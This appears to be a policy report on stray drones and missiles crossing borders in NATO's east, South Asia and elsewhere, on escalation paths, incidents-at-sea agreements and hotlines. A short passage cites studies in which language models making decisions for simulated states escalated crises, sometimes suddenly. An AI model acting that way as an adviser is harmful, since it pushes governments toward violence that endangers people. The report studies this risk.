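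The evidence applies less directly to aircraft that choose their own actions. A lost autonomous drone has no crew, just like a lost Predator, so its owner should be no angrier. But participants in Lin-Greenberg's experiments read about remotely piloted aircraft, whose routes a person had chosen. If an autonomous drone fires on a ship, its owner may truthfully say that no human chose the target. The victim might be reassured that nobody meant to attack, or alarmed that nobody can promise the other drones will not do the same. The experiments give no evidence about which reaction is more likely.

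Trump's decision to call off the 2019 strike also depended on having time to deliberate. He had most of a day to consider a response, and time at the end to ask how many people would die. Autonomous weapons on both sides could exchange fire before anyone asked that question. RAND examined this danger more directly in a wargame.

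## How could a stray machine still lead to fighting?

A stray machine leads to fighting only if people keep escalating the crisis, and so far someone has always stopped before that point. The path from a crossing to a retaliatory strike has nine steps.

| Step | What would make things worse | What has held it back so far |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Repeated attacks on targets near a border | Very little, because the attacks continue |
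| Detection | Defenders get only a few minutes' warning | Radars missed many drones, so nobody had to decide anything |
| Identification | Defenders take a stray for an attack, or an airliner for a drone | Attacks next door usually offered an obvious explanation |
| Response | Defenders hit the wrong aircraft or strike the launch site | They fired only over their own territory and often held fire |
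| Casualties | The machine, or a missile fired at it, kills people | Mostly luck |
| Blame | The operator denies everything, or the victim accuses the wrong state | Quick admissions, or a quick investigation |
| Domestic pressure | The public demands force | Latvians blamed their own defence minister |
| Alliance commitments | Allies call the crossing an armed attack | NATO held consultations and sent more aircraft |
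| Retaliation | A government strikes the other state's territory | No government has thought a stray worth it |

A crisis can escalate straight to a military strike even when a drone has killed nobody, as in 2018, when Israel bombed an Iranian drone's control vehicle in Syria. Some of the restraints on escalation are also weaker than they appear. As states buy more radars and acoustic sensors, fewer drones will cross unnoticed, and commanders will more often have to decide how to respond.

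### Russian cruise missiles in Poland, 2026

The hardest recent case involved a guided missile, which also flies itself along a stored route. On 30 July 2026, during a mass attack on western Ukraine, an armed Russian Kh-101 cruise missile fell near the Polish village of Tarnawa-Kolonia, about 90 kilometres inside the country. Polish radar picked up an object heading west at 3:40 a.m. and an F-16 went to identify it, but the signal vanished at 3:46, before anyone knew what it was (Williams, 2026, *A Russian missile has crossed into NATO airspace and fallen in Poland*). The missile left a crater 10 metres wide about 2 kilometres from the nearest homes.

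Prime Minister Donald Tusk said there was no reason to think Russia had targeted Poland, according to The Irish Times' *Nato says it will 'defend territory' after Russian missile crashes in Poland* (2026). But in September he told parliament that Russia was planning strikes on Ukraine's supporters that it would pass off as accidents.

On 20 November three more objects hit south-eastern Poland. The government first said they were two missiles and a drone, then two days later said they were three Kh-101 missiles, according to Notes from Poland's *Russia denies its missiles hit Poland* (2026). One had landed about 75 kilometres from a training area where 2,800 allied troops were rehearsing a possible mission to Ukraine. YAC News' *Russian missiles hit Poland again, Tusk rejects any accident* (2026) quotes Tusk calling the incident "an intentional provocation".

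The number of missiles and the timing support him, but not conclusively. Russia was attacking western Ukraine on a large scale the same night, and missiles landing 75 kilometres away are a fairly weak threat to an exercise.

Poland responded mildly, even though its government believed Russia had hit it on purpose. It summoned the Russian ambassador and handed over a protest note, and the foreign minister said expelling the ambassador was "one of the options". Russia denied the missiles were its own. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Drone Enters NATO Airspace* reports that when a Russian drone crossed the border on 23 November, Polish commanders let it fly back to Ukraine because they were worried about civilians below.

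Poland's alliance probably both protected and restrained it. The day before the November strike, Fox News quoted President Trump as saying that Putin had landed "a couple of little missiles, by mistake" in Poland. A Polish government that wanted to retaliate could not have counted on his support.

### The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan

At 6:43 p.m. on 9 March 2022, Pakistani air defence picked up a fast object over India. It was an unarmed BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. According to *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, by the Pakistani think tank Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, the missile flew 70 to 80 kilometres over India, turned suddenly towards the border and travelled 124 kilometres into Pakistan at up to three times the speed of sound. It came down near the city of Mian Channu at 6:50, damaging property but killing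 nobody.

The missile flew about 200 kilometres in seven minutes and was over Pakistan for roughly four of them, too short a time to consult a prime minister. Pakistan's real decision came after the impact, when it could examine the wreckage and knew there had been no explosion, which made it much easier to believe the launch was a mistake.

Pakistan announced the intrusion on 10 March, but India did not admit firing the missile until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. The EurAsian Times reports that Pakistan later asked why India had not informed it immediately, so India evidently did not use the hotline between the two armies to warn Pakistan on the evening of the launch. Under an agreement between the two countries, each air force must promptly investigate any accidental airspace violation and inform the other of the results "without delay", according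 to Eurasia Review's *Under The Shadow Of BrahMos*. India could argue that admitting the launch two days later met that standard, since the agreement requires the results of an investigation and not a warning.

Pakistan called for a joint investigation and told India to be "mindful of the unpleasant consequences" of such negligence, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*. It did not fire back. An Indian government lawyer later told a court that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. The lawyer was defending the dismissal of one of the officers responsible, so had a reason to make the mistake sound as serious as possible.

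Still, the restraint depended heavily on circumstances. The missile hit nothing important, and the two countries were not in a crisis. In May 2025 they fought for four days, and India reportedly fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases, so a misfire that week would have looked like another attack.

The dispute over blame continued after the incident. India first cited a malfunction, then human error, and Janes reported that the air force dismissed three officers in August 2022. Kazmi, writing for a think tank in Islamabad, rules out an accident and considers a deliberate launch most likely. This seems far-fetched, since India gained nothing obvious from firing an unarmed missile at a town and then apologising for it. But India took two days to explain the launch and then changed its explanation, which makes such theories easier to believe.

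### The missile at Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports blamed Russia, as did President Zelenskyy. If they had been right, Russia would have killed people in a NATO country for the first time in the war.

Correctly identifying the missile ended the crisis in about a day. President Biden said early on that its trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, then identified it as an old Soviet-made S-300 and said there was no evidence that Russia had launched it, according to SBS's *Deadly missile that hit Poland likely came from Ukraine's air defences*. Both Russia and Ukraine use the S-300, so it took the flight path, not just the wreckage, to show who had fired it, and NATO had been watching its eastern flank continuously since the invasion.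 After NATO ambassadors met, the alliance's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said a Ukrainian air defence missile had probably caused the explosion.

Zelenskyy disputed this and asked for access to the site and to the allies' data. The disagreement did little harm because NATO could blame Russia without accusing it of the strike. Stoltenberg said the incident was not Ukraine's fault and that Russia bore full responsibility for the war, according to Novinite's *Stoltenberg* (2022). Poland's prime minister said the missile had fallen "without any intention on either side".

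### The Azerbaijan Airlines jet

On 25 December 2024 Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 that was trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. The crew diverted across the Caspian Sea and crash-landed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died.

Ukraine had sent the drones on purpose and the airliner was on a scheduled flight, so neither had strayed. But the case shows that air defences can harm bystanders when they are trying to shoot down drones.

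Russian officials first suggested that poor visibility or a bird strike had caused the crash, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Missiles Exploded Near Azerbaijani Plane That Crashed Last Year, Putin Admits* (2025). Three days later Putin apologised to Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, for a "tragic incident" but did not say that Russia had hit the plane. Fortune (2024) reported that Aliyev demanded that Russia admit guilt, punish those responsible and pay compensation. The quarrel then spread to other matters. In the summer of 2025 two Azerbaijani brothers died after a Russian police raid in Yekaterinburg, and Azerbaijan arrested staff of the Russian state news agency Sputnik in Baku.

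On 9 October 2025 Putin told Aliyev that two Russian missiles had exploded a few metres from the jet, perhaps because they self-destructed. According to Carnegie Politika (2025), Aliyev accepted Putin's apology and his promises of compensation and punishment, and declared the conflict resolved.

Denial kept this crisis going for more than nine months, but the two states never came close to fighting. Azerbaijan had no prospect of winning a war against Russia, and its demands were easy for Moscow to meet. The outcome might differ between two states of similar strength that already disputed a border.

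### What the RAND wargame found

In all these cases people made the important decisions, usually after the machine had hit the ground. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame that tried to find out what would happen if machines made more of them. The game was set in a future where China dominated East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All sides had autonomous systems, and players could choose how much autonomy to give them.

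Fukuda, writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, recounts the moves:

- The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, with little effect.
- American and Japanese ships exercised near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences on fully autonomous settings. China only watched.
- On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
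- China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
- The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
- The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
- China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which took casualties and withdrew.

When the game stopped, the American side was considering strikes on Chinese carriers.

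RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the moves in the game suggest that two other causes mattered at least as much. The Americans could not interpret a signal that software had designed, and sinking a ship or shooting down an aircraft seemed a minor step as long as nobody was on board. Humans decided to launch the attack that first killed people, and Yuna Wong, who designed the game, recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that it "was a different game after that". This fits the survey evidence that governments react more strongly to deaths than to lost machines, but in the game the lost machines came first and led to the deaths.

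In the game, the United States and Japan roughly followed the arrangement that RAND thought least likely to cause escalation, in which humans make the decisions and machines do the fighting. China relied more on machines to decide and humans to fight, and it kept the initiative. A state that wants to avoid accidents may therefore feel it is giving up an advantage.

A single game can show that an outcome is possible but not how likely it is, and other players might have acted differently. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes later crisis simulations, run in early 2023, that randomly varied how much AI a rival great power appeared to use. The level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. The two results are compatible, since the CSIS players were choosing between diplomacy, sanctions and force, whereas RAND's players had weapons that could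 act before anyone made a decision.

Newer studies mostly test AI models as decision-makers. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had leading language models play simulated nuclear crises and found systematic differences between the models, so the course of a crisis might depend on which model each government used. Its states were fictional, and its victory conditions came from game theory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which five models made decisions for simulated countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. These results are a reason for caution about AI advisers, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a patrol drone strays across a border.

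A 2026 Atlantic Council wargame used long-range underwater drones, which are harder to trace to their owner than crewed submarines and have limited communications. If such a drone drifted into a foreign harbour, the finder might not know whose it was, and the owner might not know it was lost.

### Machines reacting to machines

Speed alone does not make an exchange escalate. The rule that each side follows does. If each response is *r* times as severe as the act that provoked it, then after *n* responses

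severity = severity of the first act × rⁿ

If each side answers with 10% more than it received (*r* = 1.1), the 24th response is nearly ten times as severe as the original act. If officials take six hours over each response, the 24 responses take six days, and officials have 24 chances to notice that the rule is a bad one. If software responds in ten seconds, they take four minutes. With *r* = 0.9, the 24th response is only 8% as severe as the original act, and faster machines just make the exchange die out sooner.

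*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which leaders who want to look tough program stricter border policies into their drone fleets. One violation then triggers an automatic response that violates a deeper boundary. Nothing deployed on NATO's eastern border works like this. People still order the shootdowns there, and the drones that stray mostly follow stored routes.

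Automated air defence is a nearer prospect, because human crews cannot keep up with hundreds of cheap drones. Even systems that fire only at approaching targets can cause incidents across a border. An air defence missile that missed its target caused the Przewodów explosion, and more automatic firing near a border means more strays of that kind. These systems can also misidentify aircraft. In 2003, American Patriot batteries running largely automatically shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen on their own side. If a similar system hit a neighbour's aircraft, the neighbour would have to decide whether to believe that a computer had done it.

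Many strays at once would make this worse. A battery set up for one or two intruders a night might treat twenty lost drones as an attack, because its computer would not have the jamming reports or phone calls from Kyiv that could indicate they were lost. Commanders could require human approval above a certain number of targets, but they would have the least time to give it when many drones arrived at once.

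In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird argues that if one side slowed its operations to invite talks, software programmed to exploit every opening might treat the pause as a chance to attack. He also imagines NATO sending swarms against air defences in Kaliningrad in a future war, which Moscow might read as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. A swarm that strayed towards those defences in peacetime would be less alarming, but probably only slightly.

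Explaining the behaviour afterwards could be the hardest part. When an Indian missile accidentally landed in Pakistan in 2022, India could at least blame three officers and a maintenance procedure. If machine-learning software had chosen the route, the machine's owner might not know why it had crossed, and saying so would sound like a cover story.

### How much the peaceful record proves

Sceptics make the good point that no stray machine has started a war. States have had plenty of opportunities to go to war over one, some at moments of high tension, and even Poland went no further than a protest note in November 2026.

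The record of stray crossings gives only an upper limit on the risk that one leads to fighting. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its probability per trial is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. Suppose there have been 300 stray crossings since 2022, none of which led to fighting. The chance that any one crossing does so is then probably below 1%. But crossings come in clusters, and Estonia's 39 entries fell on only 12 days. At that rate, 300 crossings amount to about 92 separate days, and the limit rises to about 3% for each day. The true figure is surely far lower, because governments have strong reasons not to fight over wreckage, but we cannot work out how much lower from the record alone.

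The mix of cases matters more than the count.

| Case | People killed | Relations between the states | When the responsible state explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrahMos, 2022 | None | Hostile, both nuclear-armed | After two days |
| Przewodów, 2022 | 2 | Friendly | Ukraine disputed it; Poland and NATO explained within a day |
| Azerbaijan Airlines, 2024 | 38 | Cordial until then, very unequal | After more than nine months |
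| Poland, November 2026 | None | Hostile | Not yet; Russia denies it |

None of these incidents both killed people on the ground and involved a hostile neighbour. KAL 007 comes closest and is evidence for the sceptics, but its victims were aboard the aircraft that strayed, not on the ground.

Governments' expectations are also changing. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a government that started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an accident was 95% sure of one after seeing a single drone. If Tusk's warning has lowered Poland's starting odds to even, a single drone would leave it only 70% sure. The remaining 30% chance that the crossing was deliberate would matter a great deal if the drone had killed someone.

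## What did the incidents-at-sea agreements achieve, and do they cover uncrewed vessels?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement after their naval crews had been deliberately harassing each other. It is still in force between the United States and Russia, and other governments have modelled more than ten agreements on it. Its drafters had crewed ships and aircraft in mind.

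### Ramming and buzzing in the 1960s

During the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy, and its ships began to appear wherever American carriers operated. Crews on both sides cut across each other's bows, flew low over decks, dazzled bridges with searchlights, and aimed guns and missile launchers at each other. In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan while it was keeping them away from a carrier. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several low passes over the carrier Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed while attempting another, killing everyone aboard the bomber (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*).

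Chai (2003), in *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*, gives several reasons for harassment at sea. It sent a political message and showed how the other side's radars and crews reacted. Captains far from home were also used to acting on their own. The worst danger was that a commander might mistake a mock attack for a real one and fire first.

The United States proposed talks in March 1968. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, four years to the day after the Tu-16 crashed.

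### What the 1972 agreement requires

Most of the rules concern manoeuvres. Ships must keep well clear of each other and must not disrupt the other side's formations or interfere with its ships while they launch aircraft or refuel. A ship may follow and watch the other side's vessels but must not embarrass or endanger them. Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming weapons, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must approach with "the greatest caution and prudence" and must not perform aerobatics over ships. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

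The agreement also requires crews to show their intentions with recognised signals when manoeuvring near each other. Each side must announce dangerous activities at sea, as a rule three to five days ahead.

Moscow wanted the agreement to set minimum distances in metres, and the US Navy refused. The agreement instead assigned a joint committee to consider whether fixed distances would work, according to *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova 2016). The two sides have never agreed on any. In 2016 the head of the Russian parliament's defence committee was still complaining about the omission. Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, argued for fixed distances in a 2018 U.S. Naval Institute article. American commanders must defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, and nobody can say exactly when a fast, low pass shows such intent. Radar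 and GPS now make distances easy to measure.

A fixed minimum distance lets a hostile pilot know exactly how close he can come without breaking the rule. But the case for setting one is stronger when software is steering, because a programmer can write "stay 500 metres away" into an autopilot much more easily than "use the greatest caution and prudence".

After an incident at sea, the US Navy informs the Russian naval attaché in Washington, and the Russian navy informs the American one in Moscow. The two navies also meet every year to review the incidents. Naval officers lead the delegations, the meetings are private, and each side knows beforehand which cases the other will raise. Photographs, charts and logs make it hard to deny what happened.

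Holding the reviews in private helped. An American diplomat who attended two of them in the 1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promising to punish him. The naval historian Winkler tells this story in a December 2023 U.S. Naval Institute article. He doubts that a Chinese admiral would do the same today, when the United States and China publish videos of each other's misconduct.

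### How far incidents fell, and why

Sources usually cite more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 afterwards. Pedrozo dates the lower figure to two years after the agreement, but Chai traces it to Navy Secretary John Lehman, who counted about 40 potentially dangerous incidents between June 1982 and June 1983. The later date is better sourced, and the two accounts may well be repeating one number. If so, there is no good count for the years just after the signing.

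The counts are uncertain in other ways too. "Serious" and "potentially dangerous" may not mean the same thing, and nobody has published the number of encounters. Since the Soviet fleet was operating farther from home by the 1980s, the risk per encounter probably fell by more than 60%. Crews also fail to report some incidents. In a 2022 message, the U.S. Navy said that underreporting of incidents with Russia was weakening the American position at the yearly reviews.

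Détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers in the early 1970s, helps explain the signing, which took place at a summit where President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev also signed the first limits on nuclear missiles. But it is a poor explanation for the fall in incidents to 40, because détente was over by 1982. Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, and President Reagan would soon call the Soviet Union an evil empire. If good relations had been restraining crews, incidents should have climbed back towards 100.

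Incidents rose at times. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around the American landing ship Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed by 26 April. At 40 incidents a year, one would expect fewer than two in 16 days across all the world's oceans (40 × 16 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.8). So many around one ship look like a campaign that someone ordered.

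The chief of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review in protest at the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A Pentagon lawyer objected that Moscow could then claim a breach and demand a new agreement, and that the review was the right place to complain. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later but declined most of the entertainment. Their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not carried out the invasion (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

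Better evidence that the agreement worked comes from cases where a complaint changed a specific practice. Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers complained. When Soviet ships obstructed the search for KAL 007 that autumn, the United States protested under the agreement. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016), the American admiral in charge of the Pacific Fleet recalled the message as "cut it out" and said that the Soviets did. An American delegate thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because it gave the service its own relationship with the US Navy, something the Soviet army lacked.

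Good relations between navies have not been enough to prevent dangerous encounters in recent years. In April 2016 two Russian Su-24 attack aircraft repeatedly flew low past the destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic. In November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet (15 metres) of an American P-8A patrol plane over the Black Sea. A critic writing in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea* lists more such encounters and regards the agreement as part of a losing effort in a Russian game of chicken. The yearly reviews mostly continued, including in 2016, when the two navies had otherwise stopped regular contact because of Crimea (Copp, 2016, *Navy chief*).

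From this record, I think détente got the agreement signed, and the agreement then kept incidents down after détente ended. It restrains captains who take risks on their own initiative, and it gives a government that wants fewer incidents an easy way to reduce them. It does much less when a government has ordered the harassment.

### The 1989 agreement on straying into territory

The 1972 agreement applies only outside the territorial sea, so it does not cover a ship or aircraft that crosses a border. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were claiming innocent passage inside Soviet waters off Crimea, and the two governments had to settle the dispute with a separate statement on the law of innocent passage.

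A second agreement deals with border crossings directly. The chiefs of the two armed forces signed it in Moscow on 12 June 1989, and it took effect on 1 January 1990. The text, published in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), lists four dangerous activities: entering the other side's territory through force majeure or by mistake, using lasers that could cause harm, hampering the other side's forces in a jointly designated "Special Caution Area", and interfering with the other side's command and control networks.

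The agreement sets out a procedure for mistaken entry. Whoever notices that a crossing has happened, or is about to, must keep trying to make radio contact. The side whose territory it is explains the situation, recommends a way to avoid the crossing and offers help. The personnel who entered take account of its instructions and either leave or go to a place it designates. There, the host side must protect their equipment, help them repair it and depart, and let them contact their embassy. Both sides must settle the incident "without resort to the threat or use of force", although each keeps its right of self-defence.

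These rules might have helped with the lost Ukrainian Su-27 that Romania escorted to an air base in 2022. They would not have protected KAL 007, because they cover only armed forces. Officials said at the signing that the pact was not aimed at such cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*.

The agreement's biggest weakness today is that so few states have one like it. Raynova lists Moscow's similar agreements with Canada, Greece and the Czech Republic, and Griffiths's *Maritime Aspects of Arms Control and Security Improvement in the Middle East* (2000) adds one between China and Russia. Incidents-at-sea agreements are more common. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members that have one with Moscow. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, where most of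 the recent strays came down, have neither kind of agreement with Russia.

Those states do share the Vienna Document with Russia and Ukraine. Under this set of political commitments among European and North American states, a government whose forces are involved in a hazardous military incident should quickly tell the others what it knows. This commitment applies whether or not a crew is involved, but it has no procedure for the minutes when a drone is still in the air.

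### CUES and the US-China memoranda

The United States and China have no incidents-at-sea agreement. They have several weaker texts that borrow from it.

| Text | Who takes part | What it does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | US and Chinese defence ministries | Sets up regular talks on safety at sea | Binding, but only as to the talks |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), 2014 | 21 Pacific navies | Standard signals, safe speeds and distances | Voluntary |
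| Memorandum on air and maritime encounters, 2014 | US and Chinese defence ministries | Rules for ships that meet, including no simulated attacks | Voluntary |
| Annex to the memorandum, 2015 | US and Chinese defence ministries | Rules for aircraft that meet | Voluntary |

In 2015, American military officials credited these understandings with preventing a repeat of the worst recent encounters, Marine Link reported. But in 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards (41 metres) of the American destroyer Decatur in the South China Sea. *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*, a commentary in Eurasia Review, described the understandings as ambiguous and voluntary.

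China's main objection is to the American presence itself, so rules on how ships pass each other safely are of limited interest to it. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state has economic rights up to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from its coast. The United States holds that foreign navies may operate and gather intelligence in this zone. China believes its rights there go beyond economic ones, and it wants foreign surveillance ships and aircraft to stay out.

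China also takes a different view of what military contacts are for. It has repeatedly broken them off in protest, usually over Taiwan, and *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart 2024) argues that Chinese officials treat them as a reward for good behaviour. Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, adds that China tends to see verification as favouring the stronger side and wants trust to come first.

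Pedrozo opposed a full incidents-at-sea agreement with China in 2012, partly because it would flatter a navy much weaker than the American one. That reason is less convincing now that China has the larger fleet by number of ships. He also argued that a navy-to-navy agreement would not bind the fishing boats, cargo ships and civilian patrol vessels responsible for much of the harassment, an objection that remains more convincing. In 2009, two Chinese cargo ships directed by government vessels tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship Impeccable was towing.

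Winkler took the opposite view in 2023, partly because the existing texts are deals between defence ministries, and he thinks Beijing might take a deal between the two governments more seriously. But he also quotes the American admiral Samuel Paparo, who believes Chinese crews have orders to be aggressive. If Paparo is right, a better text would have the same limit as the 1972 agreement.

### The Reaper over the Black Sea

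On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea. The US military said the jets dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it before one struck its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had been flying towards the Russian border and had entered an area that Moscow had declared restricted because of the war in Ukraine.

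Shugart writes that the Russian conduct would have violated the 1972 agreement if the aircraft had been crewed. The text supports this, because Article I defines an aircraft as a "manned" military craft. Under that definition, the duty of caution towards aircraft did not protect the Reaper. The word "manned" was probably deliberate, since the United States had been flying uncrewed reconnaissance jets over China and Vietnam since the 1960s. An American drone that buzzed a Russian frigate would likewise not be an "aircraft" under the agreement.

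The 1989 agreement covers drones such as the Reaper, since it defines aircraft as any military aircraft except spacecraft. However, ramming is not one of its four dangerous activities, so it doesn't ban what the Russian pilots did. The incidents-at-sea agreement does ban it, but leaves out drones.

Coverage under the 1972 agreement would not necessarily have saved the Reaper. In 2017 a Russian fighter nearly hit a P-8A, which had a crew and the agreement's full protection. But without coverage, the Reaper's operators certainly lost the right to have the case treated as a violation at the next yearly review.

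### The glider and the sail drones

On 15 December 2016 the American survey ship Bowditch was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles (93 kilometres) north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. Gliders are small, slow, unarmed machines that measure the temperature and saltiness of the water. A Chinese navy ship that had been following the Bowditch sent out a boat and took one, ignoring radio calls to give it back. China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to keep it from endangering shipping. China returned the glider five days later.

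Under the 2014 memorandum, as Shugart describes it, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without explicit consent. But its definitions appear to leave out uncrewed warships, and a glider is even less likely to count as a military vessel. If China had signed an agreement like the 1972 one, that would not have helped either, because its drafters chose the phrase "on and over the high seas" to exclude submarines, according to Griffiths.

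Iran took American sail drones twice in 2022. These are unarmed boats about 7 metres long that run on wind and solar power and carry cameras and radar. On the night of 29 to 30 August, a Revolutionary Guards ship took one in tow in the Persian Gulf and released it about four hours later, after an American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. On 1 September, an Iranian navy ship lifted two more out of the Red Sea and returned them the next day with two American destroyers nearby. The US Navy said cameras were missing from the drones. Iran said the drones had been a danger to shipping.

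Iran has no incidents-at-sea agreement with the United States and is not one of the CUES navies, so only the general law of the sea applied. Iran and China gave much the same excuse, which is easy to make about an uncrewed vessel because nobody on board can contradict it.

All the craft came back within days, and nobody was hurt. This fits the evidence that governments care less about losing machines than losing crews. But the United States sent crewed warships to recover the sail drones, so a dispute over small unarmed boats put sailors on both sides within range of each other's weapons.

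### Which clauses need a crew

Some rules fail for uncrewed craft because of a definition, and others fail because they rely on a person to see a signal or answer a call. The clauses on paperwork would work for uncrewed craft without changes.

| Clause | What it presupposes | Effect on uncrewed craft |
|---|---|---|
| 1972: definition of "ship" | A warship with a crew, or a naval auxiliary | Excludes uncrewed warships, but perhaps not a craft that may fly an auxiliary's flag |
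| 1972: no lighting up of bridges | Eyes on the bridge | Does not cover blinding a camera |
| 1972: signals between ships | Someone to read and answer them | Fails unless an operator or software can do both |
| 1972: advance notice, attachés, yearly review | Nothing about crews | Works as written |
| 1989: mistaken entry into territory | Force majeure, or a mistake by personnel | A software fault fits neither very well |
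| 1989: radio contact and instructions | A commander who can respond | Works for a remote pilot, fails for a stored route with no link |
| 1989: interference with command networks | Staff who notice it and complain | Covers jamming of a control link, less clearly jamming of GPS |
| 2014 memorandum: no lasers aimed at personnel | People to injure | Does not cover damage to sensors |
| 2014 memorandum and CUES: radio calls | Equipment for the usual frequencies | Many small craft carry none |

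The 1972 agreement's definition of a warship raises the same problem as the one in the law of the sea, because it also requires a crew under naval discipline. The 1973 protocol protects "non-military" ships from simulated attacks, and that term does not require a crew, so a company's uncrewed survey boat may have more protection than a navy's uncrewed vessel.

The entry on software faults matters most for border crossings. Suppose an American Reaper entered Russian airspace. If jamming was the cause, its crew on the ground could claim force majeure, call the Russian side and steer the drone out, much as the drafters imagined a pilot in a cockpit would. If the crew had typed in a wrong coordinate, that would be an unintentional act by personnel, and the procedure would also apply. But if route-planning software had selected the shortest route around a storm, through Russian airspace, no person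 would have made a mistake and no outside force would have intervened. Russia could then reasonably argue that the agreement did not apply.

The rule on interference would be useful around the Gulf of Finland if it applied between Russia and its neighbours. It requires forces that learn they are disrupting the other side's command networks to stop quickly. Russia could argue that satellite navigation signals carry no commands, and because the agreement applies only in peacetime, it would not oblige Russia to stop jamming Ukrainian drones. Russia's neighbours could still have used such a rule to complain about the effects of the jamming on their own forces.

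### Talks since 2024

When Shugart listed these gaps in May 2024, governments had not amended any of the texts to cover uncrewed craft. American and Chinese officers had resumed their maritime safety talks in April 2024, after Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to reopen military contacts. They met again in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii that November, but neither side announced a change to the rules.

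Russian officials have publicly raised the subject of fixed distances, but not drones. The 1972 agreement renews automatically every three years unless one party gives notice, and it last renewed on 25 May 2026. Automatic renewal has helped the agreement outlast several crises, but it also means that the two navies never have to reconsider the word "manned".

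## Do hotlines help when a machine goes astray?

Nobody can radio a drone that is flying a stored route, but an officer can phone the country that launched it or a country it is flying over. A hotline is a standing link that governments or militaries keep for urgent calls. Some of the best recent evidence that such calls help comes from Belarus and its NATO neighbours, who distrust each other deeply. Several better-known hotlines went unanswered or unused when a machine crossed a border.

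### Four kinds of line

Which hotline can help depends largely on how much time there is. At 150 kilometres an hour, a propeller drone covers the 2 kilometres from the Russian border to the Auvere power station in under a minute, and the 40 kilometres to Rēzekne in 16 minutes. A call after the crossing would have been too late at Auvere and barely in time at Rēzekne. A drone that crosses western Belarus from Ukraine to Lithuania flies about 250 kilometres, which takes an hour and 40 minutes, so Belarusian radar crews can warn Lithuania well before it arrives.

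| Line between | Who answers | What it could carry in the first minutes | What it suits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Presidential staff and translators | Almost nothing, because they know nothing yet | An apology or a promise of restraint, hours later |
| Defence ministries | A duty officer or a minister's office | A question about whose machine it is | Admitting ownership, offering an inquiry |
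| Local commanders | Air defence officers with radar screens | Position, height and heading | The same, for as long as the machine is flying |
| Air traffic centres | Civil controllers | Whether an airliner or light aircraft is missing | Closing airspace, rerouting flights |

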